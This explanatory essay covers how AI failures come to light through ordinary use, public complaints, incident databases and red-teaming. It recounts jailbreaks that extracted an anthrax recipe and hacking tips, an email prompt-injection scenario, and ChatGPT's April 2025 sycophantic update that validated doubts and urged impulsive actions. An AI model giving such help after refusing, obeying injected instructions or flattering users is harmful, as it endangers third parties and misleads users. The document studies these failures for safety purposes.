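# Harms found by ordinary users and harms found by deliberate attackers

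## Who finds a harm, and what counts as an attack

AI systems that answer questions or act on a person's behalf sometimes fail in ways that hurt people or could hurt them. Developers, researchers and regulators learn of these failures mainly when people run into them in *ordinary use* or when someone deliberately tries to provoke them. Ordinary use means using a system for its evident purpose, without wanting to cause harm or make the system fail.

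*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written by the patient's doctors, describes a harm found by an ordinary user. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history had read about the harms of table salt and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he spent three months replacing his salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online. He then arrived at an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range, and he stayed in hospital for three weeks. An example of a deliberate attack comes from *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. In London in the spring of 2026, four experts at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, asked a chatbot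 how to make anthrax as a weapon. The chatbot refused, but they kept trying, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe.

### Four questions

Most people would file the man under "users" and the Londoners under "attackers". That pair of labels runs together four questions whose answers can come apart:

1. Who discovered the failure?
2. What did the person at the keyboard intend?
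3. Did anyone defeat a safeguard?
4. Who suffered the harm?

A failure in ordinary use can easily be discovered by someone other than the user. The man with bromide poisoning did not discover anything wrong with ChatGPT himself. At first he told the hospital that he took no medications or supplements, and the doctors traced his strange blood results to the bromide and then to the chatbot.

Intent is hard to establish because the text of a conversation shows little of it. The London testers wanted the developer to fix the weakness, and they pass their results on to the companies. But a terrorist could have typed the same words, and someone reading only the conversation might be unable to tell the two apart.

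A *safeguard* is training, a filter or a rule meant to stop a model from producing harmful output. The London team defeated one, but the man with the salt did not, because his question was, as far as anyone can tell, a *benign prompt*, a request that a user with no harmful aim could plausibly make. His doctors later put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, by then an old model, and the reply included bromide. It also included a statement that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why anyone would want to know.

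The doctors in that small experiment were neither ordinary users nor attackers. They were testing the system on purpose, but they didn't bypass any safeguards or attack anyone. Deliberate testing differs from attacking, although testers very often do both.

The user himself suffered the harm in the hospital case. Nobody was harmed in London, but if a real attacker had obtained the recipe and used it, the victims would probably have been strangers who had never opened the chatbot.

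### Five cases

Different answers to the four questions give five cases worth keeping apart.

The bromide poisoning is one example of ordinary use that goes wrong. A more recent one is the lawsuit that Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, filed against OpenAI in July 2026. Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a near-fatal blood clot in the lung, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). He had spent months asking the chatbot, which then ran on the older GPT-4o model, about worsening symptoms, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals.

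**Malicious use that needs no jailbreak.** *Malicious use* is the use of an AI system to harm someone, whether or not the user had to defeat a safeguard. Voice-clone fraud is a clear example. A criminal copies the voice of somebody's daughter and phones the parents to ask for money. The voice-copying software has worked as intended, and it may have had no safeguard to defeat. A test of how well a model resists attack would miss this kind of harm.

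A real attacker can defeat a model's safeguards with a *jailbreak*, an input built to make the model produce what those safeguards should prevent. For example, a thief who wants to break into a company's network might ask a chatbot for help, be refused, and then jailbreak it into helping. The thief is the chatbot's user, which is typical of jailbreaks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses a broader term, "direct prompting attack", for any attack by a system's primary user. In casual speech, "jailbreak" has become broader still. *RICoTA* (2025) traces the word from a technical term for getting around restrictions on private systems to a label for a much wider range of user behaviour.

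**A red-teamer who imitates an attacker.** *Red teaming* is an organised attempt to provoke failures in a system in order to learn about them. The London anthrax test is an example. The same team also got a new version of ChatGPT to give hacking tips after about six hours of work. The practice is loosely defined. A 2023 US executive order described it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the risk of misuse. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues objected that this definition left the main questions open, including which risks a red team should look for and who should be on it.

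**Prompt injection** here means that a third party attacks an innocent user by hiding instructions in material the user's AI system reads, so that the system acts against the user. For example, an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email, and text planted in a stranger's message makes the assistant send confidential files to the stranger. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) lists web pages, emails and documents as the usual hiding places, and leaked data and unauthorised actions among the results. Security researchers call this "indirect" prompt injection, to distinguish it from the "direct" form, in which the user is the attacker and types the overriding instructions personally.

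| Case | Aim of the person at the keyboard | Does anyone defeat a safeguard? | Who suffers | Who is likely to discover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use that goes wrong | An everyday purpose | No | Usually the user | The user, a relative, a doctor |
| Malicious use without a jailbreak | To harm someone | No | Usually somebody else | The victim, a bank, the police |
| Real attacker with a jailbreak | To harm someone | Yes, the user | Usually somebody else | The victim or the developer, if anyone |
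| Red-teamer | To learn of the failure | Often, the tester | Normally nobody | The tester |
| Prompt injection | An everyday purpose | Yes, a third party, if there is a safeguard to defeat | Usually the user | The user, or a security team |

Real events do not always fit the table. For example, someone who jailbreaks a chatbot out of curiosity defeats a safeguard without wishing anyone harm or taking part in an organised test. But the table does show why "users versus attackers" is a poor way to divide the evidence. The victim of a prompt injection is both an ordinary user and the target of an attack, and someone who commits fraud with a cloned voice attacks a person without attacking the AI system.

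### A demonstration and an allegation

A red-team finding shows what someone can make a system do. After the London test nobody could reasonably maintain that the chatbot's safeguards kept such recipes in. The test gives no hint of how many people ask for them. It also leaves open whether the recipe would work, and whether a determined person could have got as far with a search engine. (Researchers call this last matter *uplift*: how much better people do a harmful task with an AI system than with the tools they already had.)

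Red teams can measure well how difficult a model is to attack. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost varied more than a hundredfold from the weakest model to the strongest. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. These figures matter a good deal to anyone choosing or regulating a model, but they do not measure how many criminals try to jailbreak one.

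Red teams also tend to find what they are asked to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions that ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to a single named risk with its own list of subcategories. They conclude that the instructions implicitly limit which harms an exercise can reveal.

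An incident report starts from the harm instead. An *AI incident* is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system contributed to harm or near-harm. In the bromide case, a laboratory measurement put the harm beyond doubt, but the doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, and they concede that nobody will ever know with certainty what it answered. In their paraphrase, the man recalled reading that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". If that is right, the answer may have been sound chemistry that he took for dietary advice. The system's failure is therefore a reconstruction, whereas the London testers saw the failure on their screens, where it had harmed nobody.

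Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have happened. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). If the event could plausibly lead to such harm but has not, the OECD calls it an "AI hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, also includes near-harms. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts events that could have caused harm too. Under these wider definitions, some red-team results qualify as incidents.

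Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, three of which were reports of safety tests.

### Harm, failure, severity, frequency

A *failure* is an output or action that falls short of what the developer or the user could reasonably expect of the system. A *harm* is a bad effect on somebody or something, and most harms fall into the OECD's four kinds: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Either can occur without the other. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites a study of four major chatbots in which one piece of unsafe advice was to give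 infants water to drink. That advice is a failure even if no parent acts on it. Voice-clone fraud causes harm, quite possibly without any failure in this sense.

*Severity* is how grave and lasting a harm is and how many people it reaches in a single event. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) sorts actual harm into incidents, serious incidents and disasters, and grades hazards separately. The separation matters because a red team can only report potential severity. Comparing an anthrax recipe, which could in principle kill a great many people, with the bromide, which put one man in hospital, means comparing an estimate with something that happened.

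*Frequency* needs a denominator. The *base rate* of a failure is how often it occurs per message, conversation or user in real use. It differs from the attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts judged to have produced harmful output, because the people who make those attempts are trying to succeed. Nor does a count of incidents give a base rate. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, such a count mixes at least three things, which one can write roughly as a product:

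recorded incidents ≈ exposure × harms per exposure × share of harms that anyone reports

If twice as many people use chatbots and nothing else changes, the count doubles, though no conversation has become more dangerous. A burst of press attention can have the same effect. Some entries also cover a great many cases. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the 12 entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations.

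When a very large number of people use a system, a failure can be far too rare for testers to notice and still hurt people regularly. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. If, hypothetically, one in a million of them received a dangerous answer, that would be about 230 people a week. A tester who asked a thousand ordinary health questions would have only about a one in a thousand chance of seeing such an answer.

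The evidence comes from five main sources. Users complain to the developer or in public. Red teams publish datasets of their attempts. Incident databases collect events, mostly from the news. In controlled studies, researchers give people tasks to do with an AI system or, in *field testing*, watch recruited people use one as they normally would. Conversation logs record what people typed and how the system replied, but seldom what anyone did next. Each source captures some of the five cases and little or nothing of others.

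We can ask whether ordinary users and deliberate attackers find different kinds of failure or the same kinds by different routes, how often each kind occurs, and how severe the resulting harm is.

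## How ordinary users notice and report failures

User reports often start by accident, when somebody sees an output that looks wrong during ordinary use and wonders whether it would happen again. They try a variation or two and show other people, who try their own. If enough people care, a journalist or the company gets involved.

Shen, DeVos and colleagues named this process in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021). In their field, an audit tests whether a system behaves in a socially harmful way. Outside experts usually run these tests, but in an everyday audit, users do. Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases from news and social media and divided the process into four phases: initiation, awareness raising, hypothesising and testing, and remediation, which some cases never reach. The cases concern search engines, photo labelling, translation, credit limits and similar systems, but none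 involves a chatbot.

Users find failures that a company's own testers miss, partly because testers don't share every user's background. Shen and colleagues mention a product team that spent many months removing gender and racial biases from an image-captioning system. The team learned only after release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Some failures also appear only when people use a system in ways that nobody planned for.

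### A cropped photograph

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a picture on Twitter to show that the video-calling software Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. The wide picture showed the two men side by side. At the time, Twitter automatically cropped wide pictures for previews, using a neural network that estimated where people were most likely to look. The preview showed only Madland, who is white.

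He flipped the picture so that the two men changed places, and the preview still showed only him. Another user made a long image with the politicians Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell at opposite ends, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody suggested that the software might be selecting for red, since McConnell wore a red tie and Obama a blue one, but when a user swapped the ties, McConnell still appeared. Others varied the background colour, the contrast and the number of people, and some tried cartoon characters and dogs. A Twitter engineer explained that the cropping software did not use facial recognition.

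The tie test was a controlled experiment run by people with no access to the software. Anyone with an account could repeat it in a minute, and everybody else could see the result.

Twitter apologised, and in May 2021 it dropped the cropping algorithm. The company had tested for bias before release and, according to Engadget, initially said its tests had shown no evidence of racial or gender bias. *Twitter finds its AI tends to crop out Black people* (Dave, 2021) reports that the company's later analysis found a departure from equal treatment of 4% in favour of white people and 8% in favour of women.

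The users were right that the bias existed, but anyone who had watched McConnell win every time would have expected a much bigger number than 4%. People share striking examples, and others repeat the tests that worked, so thousands of posts can show convincingly that a failure exists without measuring how common it is.

The people who find failures can be hard to classify as ordinary users, testers or attackers. Madland's first post was ordinary use. A user who uploads an image of two politicians with a large white gap between them does so only to test whether the software will fail, even if nobody organised the test. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter, is a harder case. It began producing racist and misogynistic posts in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft shut it down. Shen and colleagues treat this as a system meeting uses that its developers had not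 foreseen, but some of those users could also be called attackers.

### Who gets an answer

The same cropping software had drawn a complaint in January 2019, when a user noticed that the preview of a news article cut off the heads of two women and left their chests in view, while two men in the same picture kept their heads. Few people joined in, and the complaint had little effect. The people who started the two cases had similar numbers of Twitter followers. Shen and colleagues offer some guesses about why the later case drew more attention, including the prominence of Black Lives Matter in 2020, but they leave the question open. Twitter's 2021 analysis found no built-in "male gaze", according to Engadget, but in 2019 too few people had run tests for anyone outside the company to know either way.

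Publicity is a poor guide to whether a complaint is correct. Guests on Booking.com who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category found that the site turned this into a score of 2.5 out of 10. They were right, but they could discuss it with each other on the site only in their hotel reviews, and the case got little attention. Booking.com eventually changed its scoring. Small business owners on Yelp had a forum, and many of them believed that Yelp hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. The dispute led to almost 700 lawsuits and heavy press coverage, but the owners never proved their case.

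In 2019 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported something similar, and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation. About a year and a half later, the regulator found no illegal discrimination and blamed poor management of the card's launch. Some critics thought the regulator's audit was too weak to settle the matter.

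In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), Li, Kingsley and colleagues analysed 17,984 tweets about four cases, including the Apple Card and Twitter's image cropping. The vast majority of participants tweeted only once. Some tweets proposed an explanation, collected evidence or supplied context, while others passed the news on ("amplification") or expressed outrage ("escalation"). Li and colleagues conclude that amplification and escalation seem especially important for getting a response from companies and authorities. This is plausible, but they chose cases that were already highly visible, so the study can't show what happens to complaints that nobody notices.

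### How people search

Famous cases also leave out the early steps, when one person is still wondering whether anything is wrong. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) watched 23 people go through these steps. In an hour-long interview, each participant searched Google Images for terms that the researchers expected to return biased results, such as "librarian", "thug" or "wedding", and then looked for new examples. Participants then kept a 14-day diary of possibly harmful behaviour by any online system. Finally, small groups discussed some of the reports in four workshops.

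Twenty-two people filed 160 diary reports. Even though this was a study of "everyday users", 86 of the reports came from deliberate searching and 74 from everyday use. The 74 everyday reports don't measure how often people notice failures unprompted, because the participants had just spent an hour looking for bias and the researchers paid them $5 a report, up to $30.

Participants mostly got their ideas from patterns on the screen and from their own lives. One noticed that Google kept suggesting "wife" when they typed "nagging". Another searched for "gamer" after talking with a partner about how few women appear in video-game communities. To check a suspicion, people often ran a second search and compared the two. For example, someone who had searched for "good neighborhood" then searched for "bad neighborhood".

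Experience helps people notice problems, but it also affects how they judge them. After searching for "beautiful woman", one participant was satisfied that every race was represented, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. Some participants expected a bias, found little or no evidence of it, and still concluded that they had been right. Only 77 of the 160 reports described a problem as both harmful and connected with an algorithm. DeVos and colleagues warn against discarding the rest as noise, because an apparent mistake may be a real disagreement between social groups.

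Who volunteers also matters. The researchers invited every man who filled in the recruitment form but still ended up with half as many men as women, and no applicant described themselves as "very conservative". A company that relied on volunteers like these would probably hear a lot about some kinds of bias and little about others.

### Making a report that a developer can use

In the workshops, participants often couldn't work out what had caused a problem that somebody else had reported. One group was looking at a report of YouTube recommendations that seemed to favour men, but couldn't tell from it whether the user had personalised advertising switched on, what they had searched for before, or whether they were in a private browsing window. A developer who receives a complaint like this has the same difficulty, and also needs to know whether it is one odd result or a pattern.

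Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, tried to solve the second problem with a tool called IndieLabel. They tested it on Perspective API, which publishers use to score how toxic comments are. Checking such a system properly normally means labelling thousands of comments by hand. With IndieLabel, the user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale. The software compares those ratings with the individual ratings in Perspective's training data and predicts how this user would rate all the other comments. Online shops use a similar technique, *collaborative filtering*, to guess what a customer will like from what similar customers bought. The user picks a topic, sees where the predictions and Perspective's scores disagree, selects examples and writes a report. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour, according to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic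 Audits* (2022).

Seventeen people without technical training tried it. They found problems that expert audits had already found and some that experts had largely missed. For instance, Perspective tended to let veiled hate through and to flag slurs that the communities concerned had reclaimed. The participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when it was used as an insult, while others objected to any use of it. Developers can learn about such disagreements this way, even though they can't satisfy both groups.

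These results are encouraging for half an hour's work, though the sample was small and much of the evidence in each report depends on predictions of what the user would think. IndieLabel also suits systems that score each comment. A chatbot conversation has no single score for the user to disagree with, and the user may care about something that no list of topics covers.

More recent tools deal with this in different ways. WeAudit, a 2025 platform designed with both users and developers, is meant to help users examine AI systems and produce findings that developers can act on. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system that lets communities contribute their real interactions with language models and records what each user was trying to do and how they thought it turned out. Good tools for particular communities are still scarce, though. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators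 in Hawai'i, notes that AI developers still use existing crowdworking platforms for user audits, which may not give the most productive results.

Companies also collect complaints directly. In 2021, Twitter ran a competition to find biases in its cropping software, and *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) mentions an OpenAI contest for feedback on problematic ChatGPT outputs. Pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's reply takes far less effort, but feedback from those buttons helped cause a failure in April 2025.

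### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please the user. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. The company acknowledged that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

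The cause lay in the last stage of training. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal replies and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several *reward signals* rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

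The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also made other changes, including to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can write either a frank reply or a flattering one. The primary signal gives the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, so training favours frankness. Users' ratings go the other way, at 0.4 for the frank reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the primary signal now counts for 60% of the total and users' ratings for 40%, the totals are:

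frank reply: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64

flattering reply: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66

Training now favours flattery, although nobody has changed their mind about which reply is better. OpenAI says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and likely amplified the shift towards flattery. It gives no results from removing the changes one at a time, so it is unknown how much of the problem came from the feedback.

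OpenAI had several chances to catch the sycophancy before release. Its *offline evaluations*, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally had good results, but none of the ones used in release decisions specifically tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users and on some high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch.

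The company also ran an *A/B test*, in which it gave a small number of users the new model and compared their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it. Their reaction is limited reassurance, because the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn good ones. A more flattering model could be expected to do well.

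Some of OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem. Before each launch, experienced staff talk with the new model in what the company informally calls a "vibe check". Sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, but a few said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted its good numbers over this vague impression, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

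OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. It spent the next two days watching early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI does not say how much of the warning came from users and how much from its own monitoring.

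User feedback contributed to the failure and then helped to expose it, but these were probably different kinds of feedback. A person who presses thumbs-up is judging one reply, in which a little extra praise may be welcome. Adding up those ratings does not show that the chatbot now praises everything, which is often what people have noticed when they complain.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates. It might release some future models first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback. Most of these measures look for problems before release that ordinary users would otherwise find afterwards. OpenAI still expects to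 miss some problems, and says real-world use helps it spot subtle ones.

### What users do not report

In the GPT-4o case, the change was sudden, so users could compare ChatGPT with how it had behaved the week before, which they often can't do. If a model became slightly more flattering every month, or if somebody came to depend on it over a year, there would be no obvious moment to complain.

Users also can't report an error that they don't recognise. People usually ask chatbots about things they don't already know, so a confident wrong answer is hard to spot. The man with bromide poisoning had no complaint about ChatGPT; his doctors made the connection. In the study by DeVos and colleagues, seven participants thought that image results should reflect reality, and went on to treat the results as evidence about reality. One saw mostly women in a set of search results and concluded, "I guess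 it's a predominantly women's field." If the results were skewed, this person had learned something false from them and had no reason to object.

Shen and colleagues distinguish outputs that are harmful on their own, such as Google Photos labelling Black people as "gorillas", from biases that show up only when somebody compares many outputs. When the researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name on Google and saw an advertisement about arrest records, she couldn't tell from that one result whether race had anything to do with it, so she had to search for many names and compare the results statistically. Google Images shows a whole page of results at once, which made patterns easier for DeVos's participants to see. A chatbot normally gives one answer to one person in private, so if it advised women to ask for lower salaries than men, each woman would see only her own advice.

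Harm that the user enjoys is even harder to notice and report. Someone whose chatbot agrees that the neighbours are plotting against them may find the conversation very comforting and rate it highly. Once they firmly hold the belief, they are very unlikely to report it as an error. A relative or a doctor may notice, and in some cases the first public account comes from a lawsuit. MonitrLLM's question about how a conversation turned out would not help much, since the user would say that it went well.

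The person harmed is often not the user. Public officials use software to help decide which families a child welfare agency should investigate, or to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. DeVos and colleagues point out that the families and defendants bear the consequences but never use the software themselves. The parents in a voice-clone fraud don't use the software either. Only the criminal knows exactly how it behaved, and is very unlikely to report it.

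Finally, many people who recognise a failure never tell anyone who could fix it. One of DeVos's participants asked, "Who do I write to, to make this complaint?" Another wouldn't go out of their way to find somebody to tell, and a third had reported harmful posts on Facebook and Instagram and seen nothing happen. Li and colleagues describe a similar lack of complaints about Portrait AI, an app that redraws photographs as old paintings and often turned people of colour into white people. Its Android version had over a million installations, but they found only 1,440 tweets about the problem over 20 months. Most users went on posting their portraits without much mention of it.

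## How red teams produce their findings

A red team can ask a model for something dangerous thousands of times and keep every answer, instead of waiting for somebody to notice a failure and complain. Before it starts, somebody has to decide which harms to look for, who will do the asking, how many attempts they get and who will judge the answers. These decisions strongly affect what the team finds.

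### One exercise from start to finish

An early exercise at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is easy to follow because the company published its instructions and data. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes hiring 324 people in the United States, mostly through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, to attack models far weaker than today's.

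Anthropic asked the workers to make an AI assistant behave badly, suggested a few topics and left them to decide what was harmful. Some of the attacks were of kinds that nobody had planned for, and when reviewers later sorted a sample under 20 topic labels, they often needed the label "Other". The most common labels were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and non-violent wrongdoing such as lying. The researchers saw no attempts to get harmful computer code, even though the models' training data included code. They could have mentioned it in the instructions but preferred not to steer the workers.

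About 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Most earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, so working faster raised their hourly pay, and some reused one sentence with a word or two changed. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises, including this one, and concluded that crowds with little time choose harms that are easy to provoke and may leave more difficult ones untested. Experts had more time and looked into different risks. They can also judge what they find, whereas a crowd worker who extracts instructions for a bomb may not know whether they would work. Anthropic didn't know which of its workers could tell.

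Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At every turn the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, which doubled the chances of finding something harmful. This method is efficient for provoking an insult or a dangerous instruction, but it would never detect a chatbot that makes somebody dependent on it over several months.

At the end of each conversation, the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by their own ratings they succeeded about 35% of the time. Three reviewers then read each of 1,000 conversations, and they and the workers often disagreed about which attacks had worked. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance, or 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Other people reading the same conversations might well have arrived at a figure other than 35%.

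### How much the instructions matter

Feffer and colleagues tested this directly in their 2026 study of red-teaming instructions. They rewrote the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions, each naming one of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, or harm to people's autonomy) at one of three levels of detail. They then had one AI model follow each version to attack five models, including itself, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

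Changing the kind of harm named in the organisers' instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack, which shifted them by about 1.31.

More detailed instructions helped attackers in some cases but not others. For psychological harm, naming one specific harm produced the highest success rate, 22.7%, compared with 20.7% for the broadest instructions. For physical harm, the rate fell from 14.6% to 12.5% as the instructions became more specific. Instructions with examples did better than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), while instructions that defined harm did worse than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%). These last two results are less certain because the examples and definitions came with the original instructions, which also differed in other ways. All the attackers were programs, and people may react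 differently to the same instructions.

If an exercise finds few harms of some kind, that result therefore partly reflects the instructions the red team was given. Feffer and colleagues want organisers to publish these instructions, or at least describe them when the full text would help attackers.

### What the collections contain

The best-known public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference, with models supplied by leading AI companies. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a White House article, called it the first public event of its kind. Visitors chose tasks from a game board. According to KQED, they earned 20 points for getting a model to make a false claim about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group of people. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses.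 Here's What They Found* reports that the easiest task was getting the chatbots to do faulty maths, with 76% of submitted attempts judged successful. But participants held more than 17,000 conversations and submitted only 2,702 attempts, so they presumably left out many that had failed.

Some failures that red teams find also occur in ordinary use. Anybody can get a wrong sum from a chatbot without attacking it. In their summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the challenge's organisers point out that people naturally tell a chatbot about their preferences and circumstances, and may accidentally lead it to tell them what they want to hear.

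Red teams can also use a fixed list of harmful requests, which doesn't require a crowd. Researchers write the list, and other researchers, or their programs, try to get models to comply with the requests. The list stays the same, so anyone can repeat the test on a new model. AdvBench is the most reused dataset in the 76 red-teaming papers reviewed in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026). HarmBench, another popular list, has a standard part, a part whose requests come with background material, and a part about copyright.

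The red-teaming method WildTeaming starts from logs of real chats. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) kept only single-turn conversations that a moderation filter had flagged, and from those only the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safeguarded model, which left about 17,000. The filter would almost certainly have excluded a polite question about replacing table salt. They used the remaining prompts to learn how people try to get round safeguards, and then built a training dataset called WildJailbreak. Its attack styles come from real users, but GPT-4 wrote the underlying harmful requests, following 13 risk categories from earlier research.

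Newer exercises tend to set narrower targets. In March and April 2025, AISI and the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest with $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan (2025) lists 22 models and 44 specific harmful behaviours, all involving AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. A later competition focused on prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a benchmark built from its results, with 2,679 successful attacks on 41 behaviours and at most nine attacks for each pairing of model and behaviour. The cap keeps easy targets from dominating the benchmark, but it also means the benchmark can't show how much easier they were. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority held an exercise in which invited experts tried to make simulated apps leak a hidden piece of text (IMDA, 2026).

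| Collection | Who attacks | What they look for | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 324 US crowd workers | Any bad behaviour, with a few suggested topics | 38,961 attacks |
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 conference visitors | 21 topics, from misinformation to human rights | Over 17,000 conversations with 8 models |
| AdvBench | Usually programs | A fixed list | 520 behaviours |
| WildJailbreak, 2024 | Programs that borrow from real chats | 13 risk categories | 262,000 pairs of prompts and answers, about half of them harmless on purpose |
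| AISI and Gray Swan, 2025 | Members of the public, for prizes | 44 behaviours | 1.8 million attempts |
| Singapore, 2026 | Over 80 invited experts from 14 countries | Leaked data | 7 tasks, each in English and a regional language |

### Why two success rates may not be comparable

Suppose two teams test the same model with the same 100 harmful requests, and each request has a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer every time somebody sends it. Team A sends each request once. It gets about five harmful answers and reports an attack success rate of 5%. Team B sends each request 20 times and counts it as a success if at least one of the answers is harmful. The chance of that is

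1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

so Team B reports 64%. Someone who saw only the two percentages would conclude that Team B had tested a much more dangerous model.

Neither team has made a mistake. Team A's figure applies to somebody who asks once and gives up, and Team B's to somebody who keeps trying. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers often compare such figures anyway. One of its examples is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model, in which the new method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The researchers had generated 392 answers to each request with the new method and used the one that a scoring program rated highest. They generated only one answer to each request with the rival method. With 392 tries, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. The new method may still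 have been better, but these figures can't show that.

The AISI and Gray Swan contest produced an even wider gap. Its participants made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded 62,000 times, or about 3.4%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper that followed, reports success rates near 100%. Both figures can be correct, because if each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, 100 attempts would include at least one success 97% of the time.

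Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a fair comparison. The first, *conceptual coherence*, requires that the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. Teams A and B fail this condition. The second, *measurement validity*, requires that the requests and the judge measure what the researchers say they measure.

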